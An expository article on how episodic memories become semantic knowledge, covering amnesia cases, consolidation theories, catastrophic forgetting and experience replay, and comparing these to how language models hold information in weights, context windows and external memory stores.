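# How episodic memories become general knowledge, and the comparison with training neural networks on their own experience

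## Events, facts and the two places a network can hold information

Episodic memory is memory of a particular event, including its time and place and the sense of having been there. Semantic memory is knowledge of facts and concepts that a person can use without recalling any event in which she learned it. Much of what adults know seems to have begun as episodic memory and become semantic as they forgot the occasion but kept the content. Psychologists call this change semanticisation, but they disagree about how it happens and whether anything really moves from one part of the brain to another. Engineers who train artificial neural networks have borrowed from several of the rival accounts, because an AI system that does the same job for months accumulates records of individual sessions when it would benefit from the general lesson.

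A woman walks to a small museum on a Monday and finds it shut. Over two years she makes the same mistake five more times, once in heavy rain and once with a visiting cousin. Years later a neighbour mentions the museum, and she says at once that it is shut on Mondays, though she could not describe any of the visits. She has learned a rule that no single visit contained, and she no longer recalls the visits when she uses it. These are separate changes, since she might have learned the rule and still remembered every visit, or forgotten the visits and learned nothing.

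### Remembering and knowing

The Canadian psychologist Endel Tulving distinguished episodic from semantic memory in 1972. The year before, he had helped to run a conference in Pittsburgh on how people organise material in memory, where three papers on language understanding used a new term, "semantic memory". Tulving recalled in 1987 that this did not sound like the kind of memory psychologists had studied since Hermann Ebbinghaus's work in 1885, so he wrote a chapter on the difference. He called the other kind "episodic memory", adapting the term from a book by S. Munsat, who had written of "nonepisodic memory".

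*An historical perspective on Endel Tulving's episodic-semantic distinction*, by Renoult and Rugg, follows the idea through Tulving's later writings. His 1972 chapter defined episodic memory as memory for "personally experienced unique events" and their relations in time and space. Semantic memory was a "mental thesaurus", a person's organised knowledge of words and symbols, their meanings and the rules for using them. It allowed inference and generalisation, which episodic memory did not, and it held no record of how its contents were acquired. That missing record makes semanticisation hard to study, because nobody knows which experiences taught an adult what a museum is, whereas an experimenter testing memory for a word list knows exactly which words the person was shown.

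Tulving first offered the distinction between episodic and semantic memory as a "pre-theoretical position". By 1983 he was claiming that they were two systems that could work independently, and he had widened his definition of semantic memory from language to general knowledge of the world. From the start he described the two as partly overlapping, and later as interacting almost all the time.

A correct answer does not show which kind of memory produced it. The woman could say "shut on Mondays" whether or not she was reliving the wet afternoon. In 1985 Tulving proposed asking people directly. In his remember/know test, a person studies some words and later marks each one she recognises with an R if she can recall something of the moment she studied it, or a K if she recognises it on some other basis. Gardiner (1988), in *Functional aspects of recollective experience*, explained the difference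 to his students with two everyday cases. People normally just know their own name, but to say which film they saw last, they normally think back to the occasion.

Gardiner gave 32 students a list of 36 words. Half wrote down a word related in meaning to each one, and the other half wrote down a rhyme. An hour later they had to pick out the 36 words from a list that also included 36 new ones. Students who had thought about meaning recognised more words, as in many earlier experiments, but the entire difference was in their R answers. There were fewer K answers, and their number did not depend on how the students had studied. The K answers were not guesses, since 14 of the 16 students in each group gave more of them to old words than to new ones. Gardiner argued that R and K are more than labels for strong and weak memories, because better study should have improved weak memories too, yet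 it did not increase the K answers.

The test can't be relied on to track an event as it turns into a fact. Tulving's first recognition experiment suggested that R answers might give way to K answers, because the proportion of R answers fell over a week. But Gardiner's second experiment complicates that interpretation. His students either read one word of a pair of opposites or supplied it from its first letter, and took the test after an hour or after a week. After a week, they gave K answers to new words about as often as to old ones. A K answer in a word-list experiment can therefore reflect a familiarity that fades within days, which is very different from knowing a museum's opening hours. Gardiner left open whether K answers draw on semantic memory at all.

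Tulving (2002), in *Episodic Memory*, admitted that he had been wrong in 1972 to treat ordinary word-list experiments as tests of episodic memory, since experimenters rarely asked participants where or when something happened, or what they were aware of. By 2002 he considered autonoetic awareness, a special awareness of oneself in past time, essential to episodic memory. De Brigard, in *Episodic memory without autonoetic consciousness*, disputes that it is necessary. A comparison with machines has to leave out this part of the definition, but it can still test whether a system produces the particulars of an occasion or only the general content.

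### What damage to the hippocampus spares

Memory researchers use the word "consolidation" for two processes. Synaptic consolidation, which Sridhar, Khamaj and Asthana (2023) call cellular consolidation in *Cognitive neuroscience perspective on memory*, strengthens the connections between individual neurons in the hours after learning. The argument over events and facts is about the second process, systems consolidation, which reorganises a memory across two brain regions over days to years. One is the hippocampus, a curved structure deep in each temporal lobe that stores new events quickly. The other is the neocortex, the outer sheet of the brain, which on most accounts learns general knowledge slowly.

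The first evidence came from patients who were losing their memory. The French psychologist Théodule Ribot's *The Diseases of Memory*, published in English in 1883, describes the slow loss of memory that follows strokes, general paralysis or the wasting of the brain in old age. At first, these patients forget only recent things, such as yesterday's events or an order they have just received. Later writers called this pattern, in which new memories are lost before old ones, Ribot's law.

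Seventy years later, an operation linked this pattern to a specific part of the brain. The patient, known as H.M., had epileptic seizures that no drug controlled. In September 1953, when he was 27, the surgeon William Scoville removed the inner part of both his temporal lobes, including much of the hippocampus. *Loss of Recent Memory After Bilateral Hippocampal Lesions* (Scoville and Milner, 1957) reports that when the psychologist Brenda Milner examined him in April 1955, he gave the date as March 1953 and his age as 27. His IQ was 112, slightly higher than before the operation, but once he turned to a new task he could no longer recall the previous one. He had also lost some memories from before the surgery, including the death of a favourite uncle three years earlier, but his early memories were "seemingly normal". Loss of memories from before an injury is called retrograde amnesia, and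 it is graded when recent memories are affected more than old ones.

Later tests complicated the case. In the first formal test, H.M. had to recognise people who had become famous in different decades between 1920 and 1970. He did badly on faces from after his operation, but at least as well as other people his age on earlier ones. Squire (2009), in *The Legacy of Patient H.M. for Neuroscience*, takes this to mean that old knowledge is not ultimately stored in the region H.M. had lost. But knowing whose face it is counts as knowing a fact, and his memory for events was less well preserved. By 1984 researchers estimated that his memory loss reached back 11 years before the surgery instead of three. By 2002, when he was 76, his childhood memories seemed more like facts he had learned about himself, and he could not narrate a single event from a specific time and place.

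Perhaps, then, memories of events always need the hippocampus, and only their general content can do without it. Squire advises caution because scans from 2002 and 2003 showed that H.M.'s brain had deteriorated further, and his old memories may have faded over fifty years in which he could not refresh them. Other patients with very severe amnesia have described events from the remote past in full detail. But Miller, Chong and colleagues (2020), in *Human hippocampal CA3 damage disrupts both recent and remote episodic memories*, found that damage to one subfield of the hippocampus disrupted patients' memories of both recent and remote events. The patient K.C., described in *Memory as Social Glue*, lost nearly all of his hippocampus in a motorcycle accident in 1981. He could no longer re-experience personal events from any part of his life, yet he kept most of the facts he had learned before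 the crash. His injuries were widespread, however, so his case cannot isolate the role of the hippocampus.

Experiments on rats have not settled whether memories become less dependent on the hippocampus over time. Kim and Fanselow found that hippocampal damage wiped out a recent fear of a place but spared an old one, which did much to win acceptance for the idea that memories move. *Life, the Hippocampus, and Everything*, a neuroscientist's memoir, describes how another laboratory ran many variations of the experiment and never reliably found that older memories were better preserved. It concluded that a type of memory that depends on the hippocampus at first always does. The experiments differed, however, since Kim and Fanselow gave 15 shocks in a session and the second laboratory's animal care committee never permitted that many. One can safely say that hippocampal damage often spares old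 memories more than recent ones, and that the human evidence for this is firmer for facts than for events.

### Weights, windows and notes

A language model is a neural network, which is to say a very large piece of arithmetic. Its weights are the adjustable numbers in that arithmetic, often many billions of them, and they persist from one use to the next. Training sets them by gradient descent. The network receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next word or word fragment. The loss, *L*, is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the one that actually came next, so a confident right answer costs little and a confident wrong one costs a lot. Calculus then gives, for each weight *w*, the rate at which the loss would change if that weight changed, and every weight takes a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

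*w* ← *w* − η · ∂*L*/∂*w*

Here η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. Training repeats this step over a huge amount of text. Each passage slightly changes many weights that the network also uses for many other passages, so the finished network ordinarily has no readable record of what it learned from which document. Tulving described semantic memory in much the same way.

Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained network on a smaller set of new data. If this training uses only the new data, the network may lose old abilities. Adjusting every weight also takes a lot of computing resources, so engineers often keep the original weights fixed and train a small set of added weights, called a LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adapter. Suppose one layer holds a table *W* of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, nearly 17 million numbers. LoRA replaces *W* with *W* + *BA*, where *B* has 4,096 rows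 and 8 columns and *A* has 8 rows and 4,096 columns. Training then adjusts only 65,536 numbers, about 0.4 per cent of the original count, and engineers can remove the adapter afterwards.

The other place a model can hold information is its context window, which is all the text it can read at once. This includes its instructions, the conversation so far, and any documents a user has supplied. Reading this text doesn't change the model's weights, and the model loses the text when the session ends. Many systems therefore add an external memory store, a set of notes or transcripts kept outside the weights. The store affects an answer only after a program copies part of it into the context window.

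The museum-goer has a counterpart in a software agent (a language model that can run commands and edit files) that looks after a company's website. One day it runs the website's tests, they fail, and after a long search it finds that the local database was not running. It starts the database and the tests pass. The same thing happens in five more sessions. Each session starts with an empty context window, so the agent could repeat the search in a seventh. The company has kept all six logs and could paste them into the window next time. It could instead add a line to the store telling the agent to start the database first, or fine-tune the model on the logs and hope that the weights come to encode that rule. The logs record only six individual repairs, so the general rule has to come from somewhere else, as it did for the woman at the museum door.

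Engineers usually match the parts of such a system to parts of the brain using the theory of complementary learning systems, in which a fast learner of single events trains a slow learner of general structure. The fit is loose. H.M. could hold on to a three-digit number for 15 minutes by rehearsing it, but lost it when his attention moved elsewhere. Similarly, a language model with fixed weights and no external store can use its old knowledge and everything in the present session, but keeps nothing from the session afterwards. If this comparison holds, what the surgeon removed from H.M. resembles the external store, and the context window is closer to the immediate memory he kept. The table presents the usual mapping as a hypothesis to be tested, with the assumption behind each row.

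| In the brain | In a network or agent | In the example | What the match assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hippocampus | Context window, external memory store, or replay buffer (a stock of past examples for further training) | Six visits; six logs | Single events stay separate and available until a general version exists |
| Replay: spontaneous reactivation of a stored experience, mostly in rest or sleep | Training data drawn from past records | The visits reactivate; the model trains on the logs | Reactivation teaches the neocortex as training data changes the weights |
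| Neocortex | Weights | "Shut on Mondays"; "start the database first" | Repetition leaves general knowledge that the person or system can use, beyond a copy of the six records |

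## The transfer view: replay slowly teaches the neocortex

The mapping in that table comes from a theory that dates to 1971, when the British neuroscientist David Marr proposed that the hippocampus stores experiences during the day and replays them to the neocortex overnight. He thought the neocortex then sorted them into categories. Over the next two decades, Larry Squire and his collaborators developed the related idea that a memory needs the hippocampus only for a limited time. In 1994, Alvarez and Squire built a small network model of the two regions. When they removed its hippocampus, the model lost recent memories more than old ones.

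This account became the standard model of systems consolidation. An event first causes strong changes in the hippocampus. Later reactivations each make small changes in the neocortex until it can produce the memory by itself. Sridhar and colleagues still described systems consolidation in roughly these terms in 2023. The neocortex builds its own version of the memory while the one in the hippocampus fades. Researchers often call this a transfer, though nothing has to leave the hippocampus.

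If the neocortex ends up with the knowledge, as the standard model holds, why doesn't the brain store it there at once? McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly (1995), in *Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex*, found an answer in the failures of artificial neural networks.

### What goes wrong with a single store

In 1989 McCloskey and Cohen trained a small network on the 17 sums that add one to a digit, such as 4 + 1 and 1 + 9. Once it had learned them, they trained it on the 17 sums that add two. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) reports that within five rounds of the new training, the network's score on the old sums fell from 100 to 20 per cent. After five more rounds it was 1 per cent, and by the fifteenth round the network could not answer any of them. McCloskey and Cohen called this catastrophic interference, and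 most engineers now call it catastrophic forgetting.

This forgetting happens because the old and new sums share weights. The weights that turn "4 + 1" into 5 also help to produce the answer to "4 + 2". Training on "4 + 2" pushes those weights towards values that give 6, and because the old sums never come up again, no error on "4 + 1" pushes them back.

People forget more gradually. In a 1959 experiment by Barnes and Underwood, participants learned to answer each nonsense syllable in a list with an adjective (*dax* with *regal*, for example), and then learned a new adjective for each syllable. When they had stopped improving on the second list, they could still recall more than half of the first. On a similar task, McCloskey and Cohen's network lost almost the entire first list before it got any item on the second list right.

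Some animals may forget more like the network does. French describes rats that learned to press a lever when food was due, 40 seconds into each trial. The experimenters changed the interval to 8 seconds and later changed it back to 40. The rats adjusted to the second change no faster than they had to the first, as if nothing remained of the original training. Rats that had learned both intervals together could later switch between them quickly.

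One remedy is to make the patterns of activity for different items overlap less, so that they share fewer weights. French and others tried this in the early 1990s, and it reduced the forgetting. But it also reduced generalisation, because what a network learns about robins helps it with sparrows only if the two share weights.

### Teaching a network about penguins

McClelland and colleagues kept the shared weights but changed the order of training. They used a network that David Rumelhart had designed to learn simple facts about living things. One group of input units represents the thing, such as a robin or an oak, and another represents a relation: *is a*, *has*, *can* or *is*. Given "robin" and "can", the network should switch on the output units for *grow*, *move* and *fly*. Between input and output, each thing activates a pattern across eight internal units. Training, rather than the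 designers, determined these patterns and therefore which things had similar ones.

The network went through all the facts 500 times, and its weights changed slightly after each fact. After 25 passes the patterns were still almost random, and the oak's pattern was closer to the canary's than to the pine's. By 200 passes plants had separated from animals. By 500, trees had separated from flowers and birds from fish, because things that require similar answers had acquired similar patterns. The researchers then added one fact about a new animal, that a sparrow is a bird, and mixed it in with the old facts. The sparrow acquired a pattern like the robin's and the canary's, so the network also answered other questions about it correctly when the answers depended on what these birds have in common.

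A penguin is harder, because it is a bird that swims and cannot fly. McClelland and colleagues trained the network on the penguin in two ways, with the same starting weights and learning rate. In focused training, the network received only the penguin facts, over and over. In interleaved training, it received the penguin facts mixed in with the full set of facts about robins, oaks and everything else.

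With focused training the network learned about the penguin faster, but it began to treat all animals, and to a lesser extent plants, as things that swim and do not fly. Its answers improved slightly for fish but became much worse for other birds. Interleaved training was slower, even counting only the penguin examples, but the network eventually learned about the penguin correctly with hardly any damage to its other knowledge.

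The slowness is useful for a statistical reason. By "structure", McClelland and colleagues mean any regularity that holds across experiences and could help with new ones, and a single experience can't reveal it. Suppose a system stores one number, *w*, for the proportion of birds that fly, and corrects it after each bird:

*w* ← *w* + η · (*x* − *w*)

Here *x* is 1 if the bird flies and 0 if it doesn't, and η is again the learning rate. If *w* is 0.9, one penguin lowers it to 0.45 when η is 0.5, but only to 0.891 when η is 0.01. A small learning rate makes *w* an average over many birds, whereas with a learning rate of 1 it would depend only on the last bird.

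Another reason networks with several layers need small steps is that the best change to one weight depends on the values of the others. If all the weights change a lot at once, the corrections undermine each other.

Small steps are not enough, however. The learning rate was the same in both kinds of penguin training, yet under focused training many small steps in one direction still ruined the network's knowledge of other birds. Training also has to keep presenting the old facts, so that errors on them can pull the weights back.

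### Two learners and a fading trace

A brain that could learn only in this way would learn too slowly for ordinary life. Kumaran, Hassabis and McClelland, in *What Learning Systems do Intelligent Agents Need?* (2016), give the example of meeting a lion at a watering hole. Someone who survives should avoid the place after that one encounter.

In the theory of complementary learning systems, the hippocampus does this fast learning. It uses a small number of neurons to store a compressed version of the neocortex's activity during each event. In the dentate gyrus, a region at the entrance to the hippocampus, probably no more than 1 per cent of the neurons are active at once. Two random patterns this sparse share on average only 1 per cent of their active neurons, so storing one barely disturbs the other. When part of a pattern recurs, such as the sight of the watering hole, strengthened connections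 restore the rest. But similar events get dissimilar patterns, which makes it harder to generalise from them.

During rest and sleep, the hippocampus reactivates stored events and, through its return connections, the corresponding patterns in the neocortex. Each reactivation slightly changes the neocortical connections. On this account, deliberate recall has the same effect. The hippocampus therefore supplies training data to the neocortex, which receives new events gradually, mixed with older material. McClelland and colleagues were less sure where the older material comes from, but suggested that some comes from everyday experience and some from patterns that the neocortex reactivates during sleep.

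During this process, a memory can lose the details of where and when it was formed. McClelland and colleagues imagine someone who watched on television as Neil Armstrong stepped onto the moon, during a party for a grandfather's 70th birthday. If later reactivations happen in many different contexts and leave out the party, the neocortex learns Armstrong's words but keeps no reliable memory of where the person heard them. If the reactivations include the party, the neocortex gradually learns that too. McClelland and colleagues therefore see no special distinction between facts and events. Both depend on the hippocampus at first and can later become independent of it. This claim is open to challenge because H.M. in old age and K.C. after his accident still knew many facts but could not relive events.

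McClelland and colleagues also reduced the theory to a few equations. Let *H* be the strength of a memory in the hippocampus and *N* its strength in the neocortex, each between 0 and 1. The hippocampal trace decays at a rate *d* per day:

*H*(*t*) = *H*(0) · exp(−*d* · *t*)

Meanwhile the neocortical trace changes each day by

Δ*N* = *c* · *H* · (1 − *N*) − *k* · *N*

The consolidation rate, *c*, combines how often a full-strength trace reactivates with how much the neocortex learns each time. It is multiplied by *H* because a weak trace reactivates less often, and by (1 − *N*) because a nearly complete memory has little left to gain. The last term is forgetting in the neocortex, at rate *k*. A person or animal answers from the hippocampus if possible and otherwise from the neocortex. Ignoring guesses and differences between cues, the chance of a correct answer is *H* + (1 − *H*) · *N*.

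For a simple case, let *H* start at 1, with *d* = 0.1, *c* = 0.03 and no forgetting in the neocortex. If the neocortex starts with nothing and learns continuously, the equations have an exact solution:

*N*(*t*) = 1 − exp[−0.3 · (1 − exp(−0.1 · *t*))]

The table shows what happens to a memory if the hippocampus stops working on a given day after the event.

| Day of damage | Strength in hippocampus | Strength in neocortex | Correct answers before damage | Correct answers after damage |
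|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 3% | 91% | 3% |
| 5 | 61% | 11% | 65% | 11% |
| 10 | 37% | 17% | 48% | 17% |
| 30 | 5% | 25% | 29% | 25% |

This is the amnesia gradient Ribot described. Damage on day 5 leaves 11 per cent of the memory, and damage on day 30 leaves 25 per cent, although the healthy brain remembers less on day 30 than on day 5. The neocortex learns little more after day 30 in this example, because the hippocampal trace has almost gone. Its limit is 1 − exp(−*c*/*d*), or about 26 per cent. If the hippocampal trace faded half as fast, the limit would be 45 per cent.

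The same process can turn memories of events into knowledge of facts. The museum-goer found the door closed on a Monday on all six visits, but her cousin was with her on only one. If each visit leaves its own trace with the rates above, the memory of her cousin reaches at most 26 per cent in the neocortex, while the memory of the closed door gets six times as much training and reaches 1 − exp(−1.8), or 83 per cent. McClelland and colleagues explain that old memories are schematic because what many experiences share outlasts what was peculiar to one.

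McClelland and colleagues fitted the full equations to four experiments, and their estimates of how quickly memories decay in the hippocampus varied widely. The estimated half-life was under three days for rats that came to prefer cinnamon- or chocolate-flavoured food after meeting a rat that had just eaten it, and about two weeks for Kim and Fanselow's rats, which had received painful shocks. It was about 20 days for monkeys that had learned which object in each of 100 pairs earned a reward, and nearly two years for depressed patients who answered questions about old television programmes before or after electroconvulsive therapy. The researchers suggested that painful events leave more durable traces, and that the human neocortex may learn especially slowly because people have so much complicated structure to discover.

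In the experiments, animals with brain damage did better on material they had learned longer before surgery. Monkeys that lost the hippocampus and nearby cortex chose correctly just over 60 per cent of the time on pairs they had learned about a week before surgery, where guessing would give 50. On pairs learned 11 weeks before, they scored about 70 per cent, much like undamaged monkeys. This counts against a simpler explanation, in which the brain stores two independent copies at the start and the hippocampal copy fades faster. That would narrow the gap between damaged and healthy animals over time, but it could not make damaged animals do better on older memories than on newer ones.

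The good fits are weaker evidence than they look, because the model has five adjustable numbers for each experiment and each experiment tested only a handful of delays. McClelland and colleagues also treated the hippocampus as a source of training examples instead of simulating it. The gradient they set out to explain does not always appear, and one laboratory repeatedly failed to find it in rats.

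### Looking for the teacher at work

The theory requires the hippocampus to reactivate events without a cue. In 1994 Wilson and McNaughton found signs of this in sleeping rats. They recorded 50 to 100 neurons at a time in CA1, a region of the hippocampus. Many neurons there are place cells, which fire when the animal is in a particular spot. Neurons that fired together while a rat explored tended to fire together afterwards, when it was resting or asleep in a different apparatus. They had not done so during sleep before the exploration.

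This reactivation occurs during sharp-wave ripples, brief bursts in which large groups of hippocampal neurons fire at almost the same time. Later recordings, which Kumaran and colleagues review, showed place cells firing in the order of an earlier journey but about 20 times faster, so the hippocampus can replay one event many times in a single sleep. Researchers have also recorded matching activity in parts of the neocortex, as the theory requires. Other theories address which memories the hippocampus replays.

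Researchers have to interrupt replay to find out whether it causes learning. In 2009 Girardeau and colleagues detected ripples in sleeping rats and cut them short with electrical pulses. These rats were slower to learn which arms of a maze held food than rats that received pulses outside the ripples. In another experiment, researchers blocked the output of the hippocampal region CA3 in mice that had just learned to fear a place. Kumaran and colleagues report that this reduced ripples and impaired consolidation.

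These experiments show that ripples matter for memory, but ripples might help by strengthening the trace within the hippocampus rather than by training the neocortex. Kumaran and colleagues prefer that explanation for some of the benefits people get from one night's sleep, because on their theory a single night is usually too short to build a full neocortical memory.

In 2017 Kitamura and colleagues looked for the memory trace in the neocortex by labelling the neurons that were active while mice learned to fear a place. These neurons, called engram cells, could later be switched on with light. Within days of the learning, switching on the labelled cells in the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the neocortex, produced fear. But putting the mouse back in the place did not yet activate them. They began to respond to the place over about two weeks, helped by input from the hippocampus, while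 the hippocampal engram cells stopped responding to it. The transfer view predicts this slow maturing. Surprisingly, though, the neocortical cells were already selected during the original learning, so the later process looks more like strengthening a memory than moving one.

Cheng (2013), in *The CRISP theory of hippocampal function in episodic memory*, questions whether replay is a copy of experience. In one experiment, the order in which hippocampal cells fired at rest predicted their order on a track the animals had not yet run, even when they had never been on such a track before. Other recordings included firing sequences for routes the animal had never taken. Cheng concludes that the hippocampus has ready-made sequences and attaches new events to them. If so, similar sequences before and after an event are poor evidence that the event produced them. Wilson and McNaughton compared sleep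 before and after the experience and found the correlations only afterward, so ready-made sequences can't easily explain their result.

Cheng's alternative mainly concerns how the hippocampus stores an event. An event attached to a ready-made sequence could still be replayed in sleep and train the neocortex. But Cheng also cites studies in which animals lost even old memories of places after hippocampal damage, and these findings directly challenge the transfer view.

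### When the neocortex learns quickly

The 1995 theory implied that the neocortex has to learn slowly. In 2007 Tse and colleagues found a case in which it seemed to learn quickly. They trained rats in an arena 1.6 metres square, where the flavour of a piece of food in the start box indicated where the rat could find more. The rats took several weeks to learn six pairs of flavours and locations. The experimenters then introduced two new flavours with two new locations, and the rats learned each pair from a single exposure.

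The rats needed a hippocampus to learn the new pairs, but the memories survived when the experimenters removed it two days later. Rats that met new pairs in an unfamiliar arena did not learn them in one go. The six old pairs had apparently given the animals a schema, an organised body of knowledge that the new pairs fitted into. A follow-up experiment in 2011 measured the activity of genes associated with changing connections between neurons. Only 80 minutes after rats met new pairs, these genes were more active in the neocortex if the arena was familiar than if it was unfamiliar.

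McClelland (2013), in *Incorporating Rapid Neocortical Learning of New Schema-Consistent Information Into Complementary Learning Systems Theory*, replied by returning to the network of living things. The penguin had contradicted what the network knew about birds. This time McClelland also tried a new bird that could fly. The network learned about it rapidly and without damage to its old knowledge, whereas a new bird that swam but could not fly still needed slow, interleaved training. The learning rate was equally small in both cases, but the weights changed much more for the bird that could fly. In a network with several layers, how much a weight changes depends on the learning rate and on what the other weights already encode, so a network with a well-formed category for birds can add another ordinary bird to it with little practice.

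Kumaran and colleagues therefore revised the theory. In their version, how fast the neocortex learns depends on existing knowledge, and only information that conflicts with that knowledge has to enter slowly. They also point out that even a few minutes with a working hippocampus allow time for several replays, so the rats could have replayed what they learned many times in two days.

The reply explains how fast learning could be safe, but the simulation is only a loose match for the experiment. We can infer that a new bird flies because it is a bird, but nothing about the first six flavours implies that nutmeg means a particular spot. The rats already had a map of the arena and the general rule that flavours indicate places, which may make a new pair easier to learn without making it predictable. The revised theory therefore needs a way to measure, in advance, how well new information fits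 a schema. Otherwise, its defenders can attribute any fast learning to a good fit and any slow learning to a poor one.

### Experience replay in machines

Engineers had begun to train networks on stored experience before the 1995 theory appeared. In 1992 Long-Ji Lin described experience replay for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. Lin's programs stored their steps and trained on them repeatedly, rather than learning from each step once and discarding it. They learned more from each step as a result, which is valuable when a robot has to gather experience in real time.

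The method became famous in 2015 with the Deep Q-Network, or DQN, a DeepMind system that learned to play a wide range of Atari 2600 games at a human level. For each step of play, DQN stored the screen, its move, the reward and what came next. As it played, it trained on random samples of these records. Without them, it would have trained on long runs of nearly identical screens, determined by the moves it currently favoured. When the developers disabled replay, performance fell to at best about 30 per cent of its level with replay.

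Kumaran and colleagues, two of whom worked at DeepMind, describe DQN's replay as drawing on complementary learning systems theory. Both use a store of single experiences to supply mixed training data to a network that learns gradually. But DQN kept exact records and sampled them uniformly, while in the theory, the hippocampus keeps compressed traces that fade at different rates.

DQN's success also doesn't show that the neocortex learns as the network does. McClelland and colleagues acknowledged in 1995 that the usual method of calculating weight changes looked biologically unrealistic. They argued that this did not matter, because any learner that extracts structure from examples one at a time, without storing them, has to average over many examples.

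For the software agent with six logs of a stopped database, fine-tuning on the logs alone would be focused training. Experience replay would mix them with examples of the other work the model has to keep doing, though only experiments can show how much a modern language model forgets without this precaution. An engineer can also keep the logs indefinitely after training. It is less clear whether the brain does something similar, and Kumaran and colleagues list what happens to the hippocampal trace after consolidation as an open question for their theory.

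## The transformation view: a general version forms while the event stays in the hippocampus

Nadel and Moscovitch (1997), in *Memory consolidation, retrograde amnesia and the hippocampal complex*, proposed that the hippocampal trace of an event stays, and that people need it to remember the event in detail, however old the memory is.

Patients with extensive damage to the hippocampus and its surroundings had often lost 25 to 40 years of personal memories, and some had lost them all. On the standard model, consolidation would have to take that long. For much of history that was close to an average lifetime, so most people would have died before consolidating a single personal memory. Knowledge of facts held up better. One patient could not remember personal or public events from certain years, yet he could define words that entered the language during those years, such as "AIDS" and "telecom".

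### One event, many traces

Nadel and Moscovitch's multiple trace theory starts from the same assumption as the standard model. Whenever a person attends to something, the hippocampus stores an index to the neocortical neurons that represent what she saw, heard and thought.

The two theories differ about what happens when she thinks of the event again. Suppose the museum-goer tells a friend in a café about her wet walk to the locked door. The hippocampus stores the conversation too, in a new trace that points to many of the same neocortical neurons as the first one, plus some for the café. After several retellings she has several overlapping traces, and the overlap makes it easier to extract a fact, such as the museum's closing day, and add it to what she already knows. She can then use the fact without her hippocampus, but she still needs it to recall the street and the rain. In Nadel and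 Moscovitch's example, remembering where you first tasted a mango always requires the hippocampus, but knowing that it is a fruit does not.

Some simple arithmetic shows how extra traces could produce Ribot's pattern without any transfer. Suppose brain damage destroys each hippocampal trace with probability *f*, independently of the others, and one surviving trace is enough for recall. A memory with *n* traces then survives with probability

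1 − *f*ⁿ

If *f* is 0.5, a recent event with one trace has a 50 per cent chance of surviving, and an old event with five traces has a 97 per cent chance. A detail included in only one of the five traces still has a 50 per cent chance. If *f* is 1, no trace survives, however old the event. The theory therefore predicts that partial damage will spare old events more than recent ones, while complete damage will remove detail from memories of every age. On the transfer view, old events should survive even complete damage.

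The first of these predictions has not held up well. Moscovitch and Gilboa, in *Systems consolidation, transformation and reorganization*, acknowledge that the size of the hippocampal damage does not predict how far back the memory loss extends, in people or in rats. This weakens the explanation of the gradient more than it does the central idea. Nadel and Moscovitch had said in 1997 that multiple traces were only one way to explain why old memories sometimes survive, and that each reactivation might instead add new routes to a single trace.

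The review *Role of the hippocampus in systems consolidation of remote fear memory* contrasts multiple trace theory with indexing theory, which also keeps the hippocampus involved. In multiple trace theory, recalling an old memory recruits a new group of hippocampal cells. In indexing theory, groups of cells in the hippocampus and neocortex continue to be active together. Moscovitch and Gilboa describe a 2013 experiment in which Tayler and colleagues tagged the cells that were active while mice learned a fear, then checked which cells were active weeks later. The active cells were much the same in the neocortex but had changed in the hippocampus. This is consistent with new hippocampal traces, but it could also mean that the old trace had lost some of its detail.

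### An old fear in a new box

Winocur, Sekeres and Gilboa later worked with Moscovitch to develop the idea into trace transformation theory, which distinguishes several versions of a memory. A detailed memory of a birthday party includes how the cake tasted and what everyone wore, while its gist includes only the central events. A schema covers what usually happens at birthday parties, and semantic knowledge includes what a birthday is. A person can form several of these versions at once, and they can coexist for years. Which one she uses depends on the age of the memory and what she is trying to do. The theory links detail to the posterior (back) part of the hippocampus, gist to the anterior (front) part, and schemas to an area low in the middle of the prefrontal cortex. The theory also holds that whenever a memory comes to depend on a different part of the brain, its content must have changed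 too.

Winocur, Moscovitch and their colleagues tested this rule using the fear experiments that had helped establish the standard model. They gave rats shocks in one box and later put them in either the same box or a similar one. Soon after training, healthy rats froze only in the original box, but after a long delay they froze in both. Rats that lost the hippocampus soon after training froze in neither, while those that lost it after a long delay froze in both. The fear that remained without the hippocampus was therefore less specific than the rats' original fear. An experimenter who tested them only in the original box would have concluded that the memory had moved out of the hippocampus unchanged.

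Other experiments indicate that the specific memory was still there. When researchers damaged the medial prefrontal cortex long after training, rats stopped freezing in the new box but still froze in the original one. The fear disappeared completely only when researchers damaged the hippocampus as well. Winocur's group also found that returning rats to the original box after 28 days made their fear specific to that box again, and that damaging the hippocampus then erased the memory once more.

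The transfer view can explain why fear generalises, but it less easily explains why the specific version returns and depends on the hippocampus again. An engineer who accepted the transformation view would keep the software agent's six logs after training on them, because the weights would hold only the general version.

A 2019 experiment by de Sousa and colleagues partly supports both views. The day after mice had learned to fear a place, the researchers reactivated cells in part of their neocortex during sleep. The fear generalised sooner than usual and depended less on the hippocampus. Neocortical reactivation therefore seems to build up the general version, as the transfer view holds, but that version still differs from the original.

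Trace transformation theory risks explaining every result after the fact. If old memories survive hippocampal damage, its defenders can say that the memories had become general, and if they don't, that they had stayed specific. The problem is especially clear in *Life, the Hippocampus, and Everything*, which describes a laboratory that never found a reliable gradient, even though an old fear that had become general should have survived the damage. Only experiments that measure how specific a memory is, as Winocur's does with a second box, can show that the theory is wrong.

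### Can amnesic patients relive the distant past?

The theory predicts that someone without a working hippocampus cannot relive any event, however old. K.C. fits this prediction, but defenders of the standard model object that memory loss covers a lifetime only when damage extends beyond the hippocampus, as his did. They also argue that amnesic patients lose track of their stories and wander off the subject. Dede and colleagues reported in 2016 that patients perform normally when given suitable guidance.

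Moscovitch and Gilboa reply that damage to a single hippocampal subfield, or to the pathway carrying its output, can remove detail from old memories, citing the patients of Miller and colleagues as an example. But in 1997 Nadel and Moscovitch knew of two patients with damage to one subfield who had lost few or no memories of personal events, so small injuries evidently don't all have the same effect.

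On the second objection, Moscovitch and Gilboa point to the Autobiographical Interview, in which the interviewer asks follow-up questions if a story stops or wanders. Scorers then count details that belong to the event separately from general remarks. The questions helped both patients and healthy people, but the gap between them didn't close. Patients also did worse at recognising details of their past, which doesn't require telling a story.

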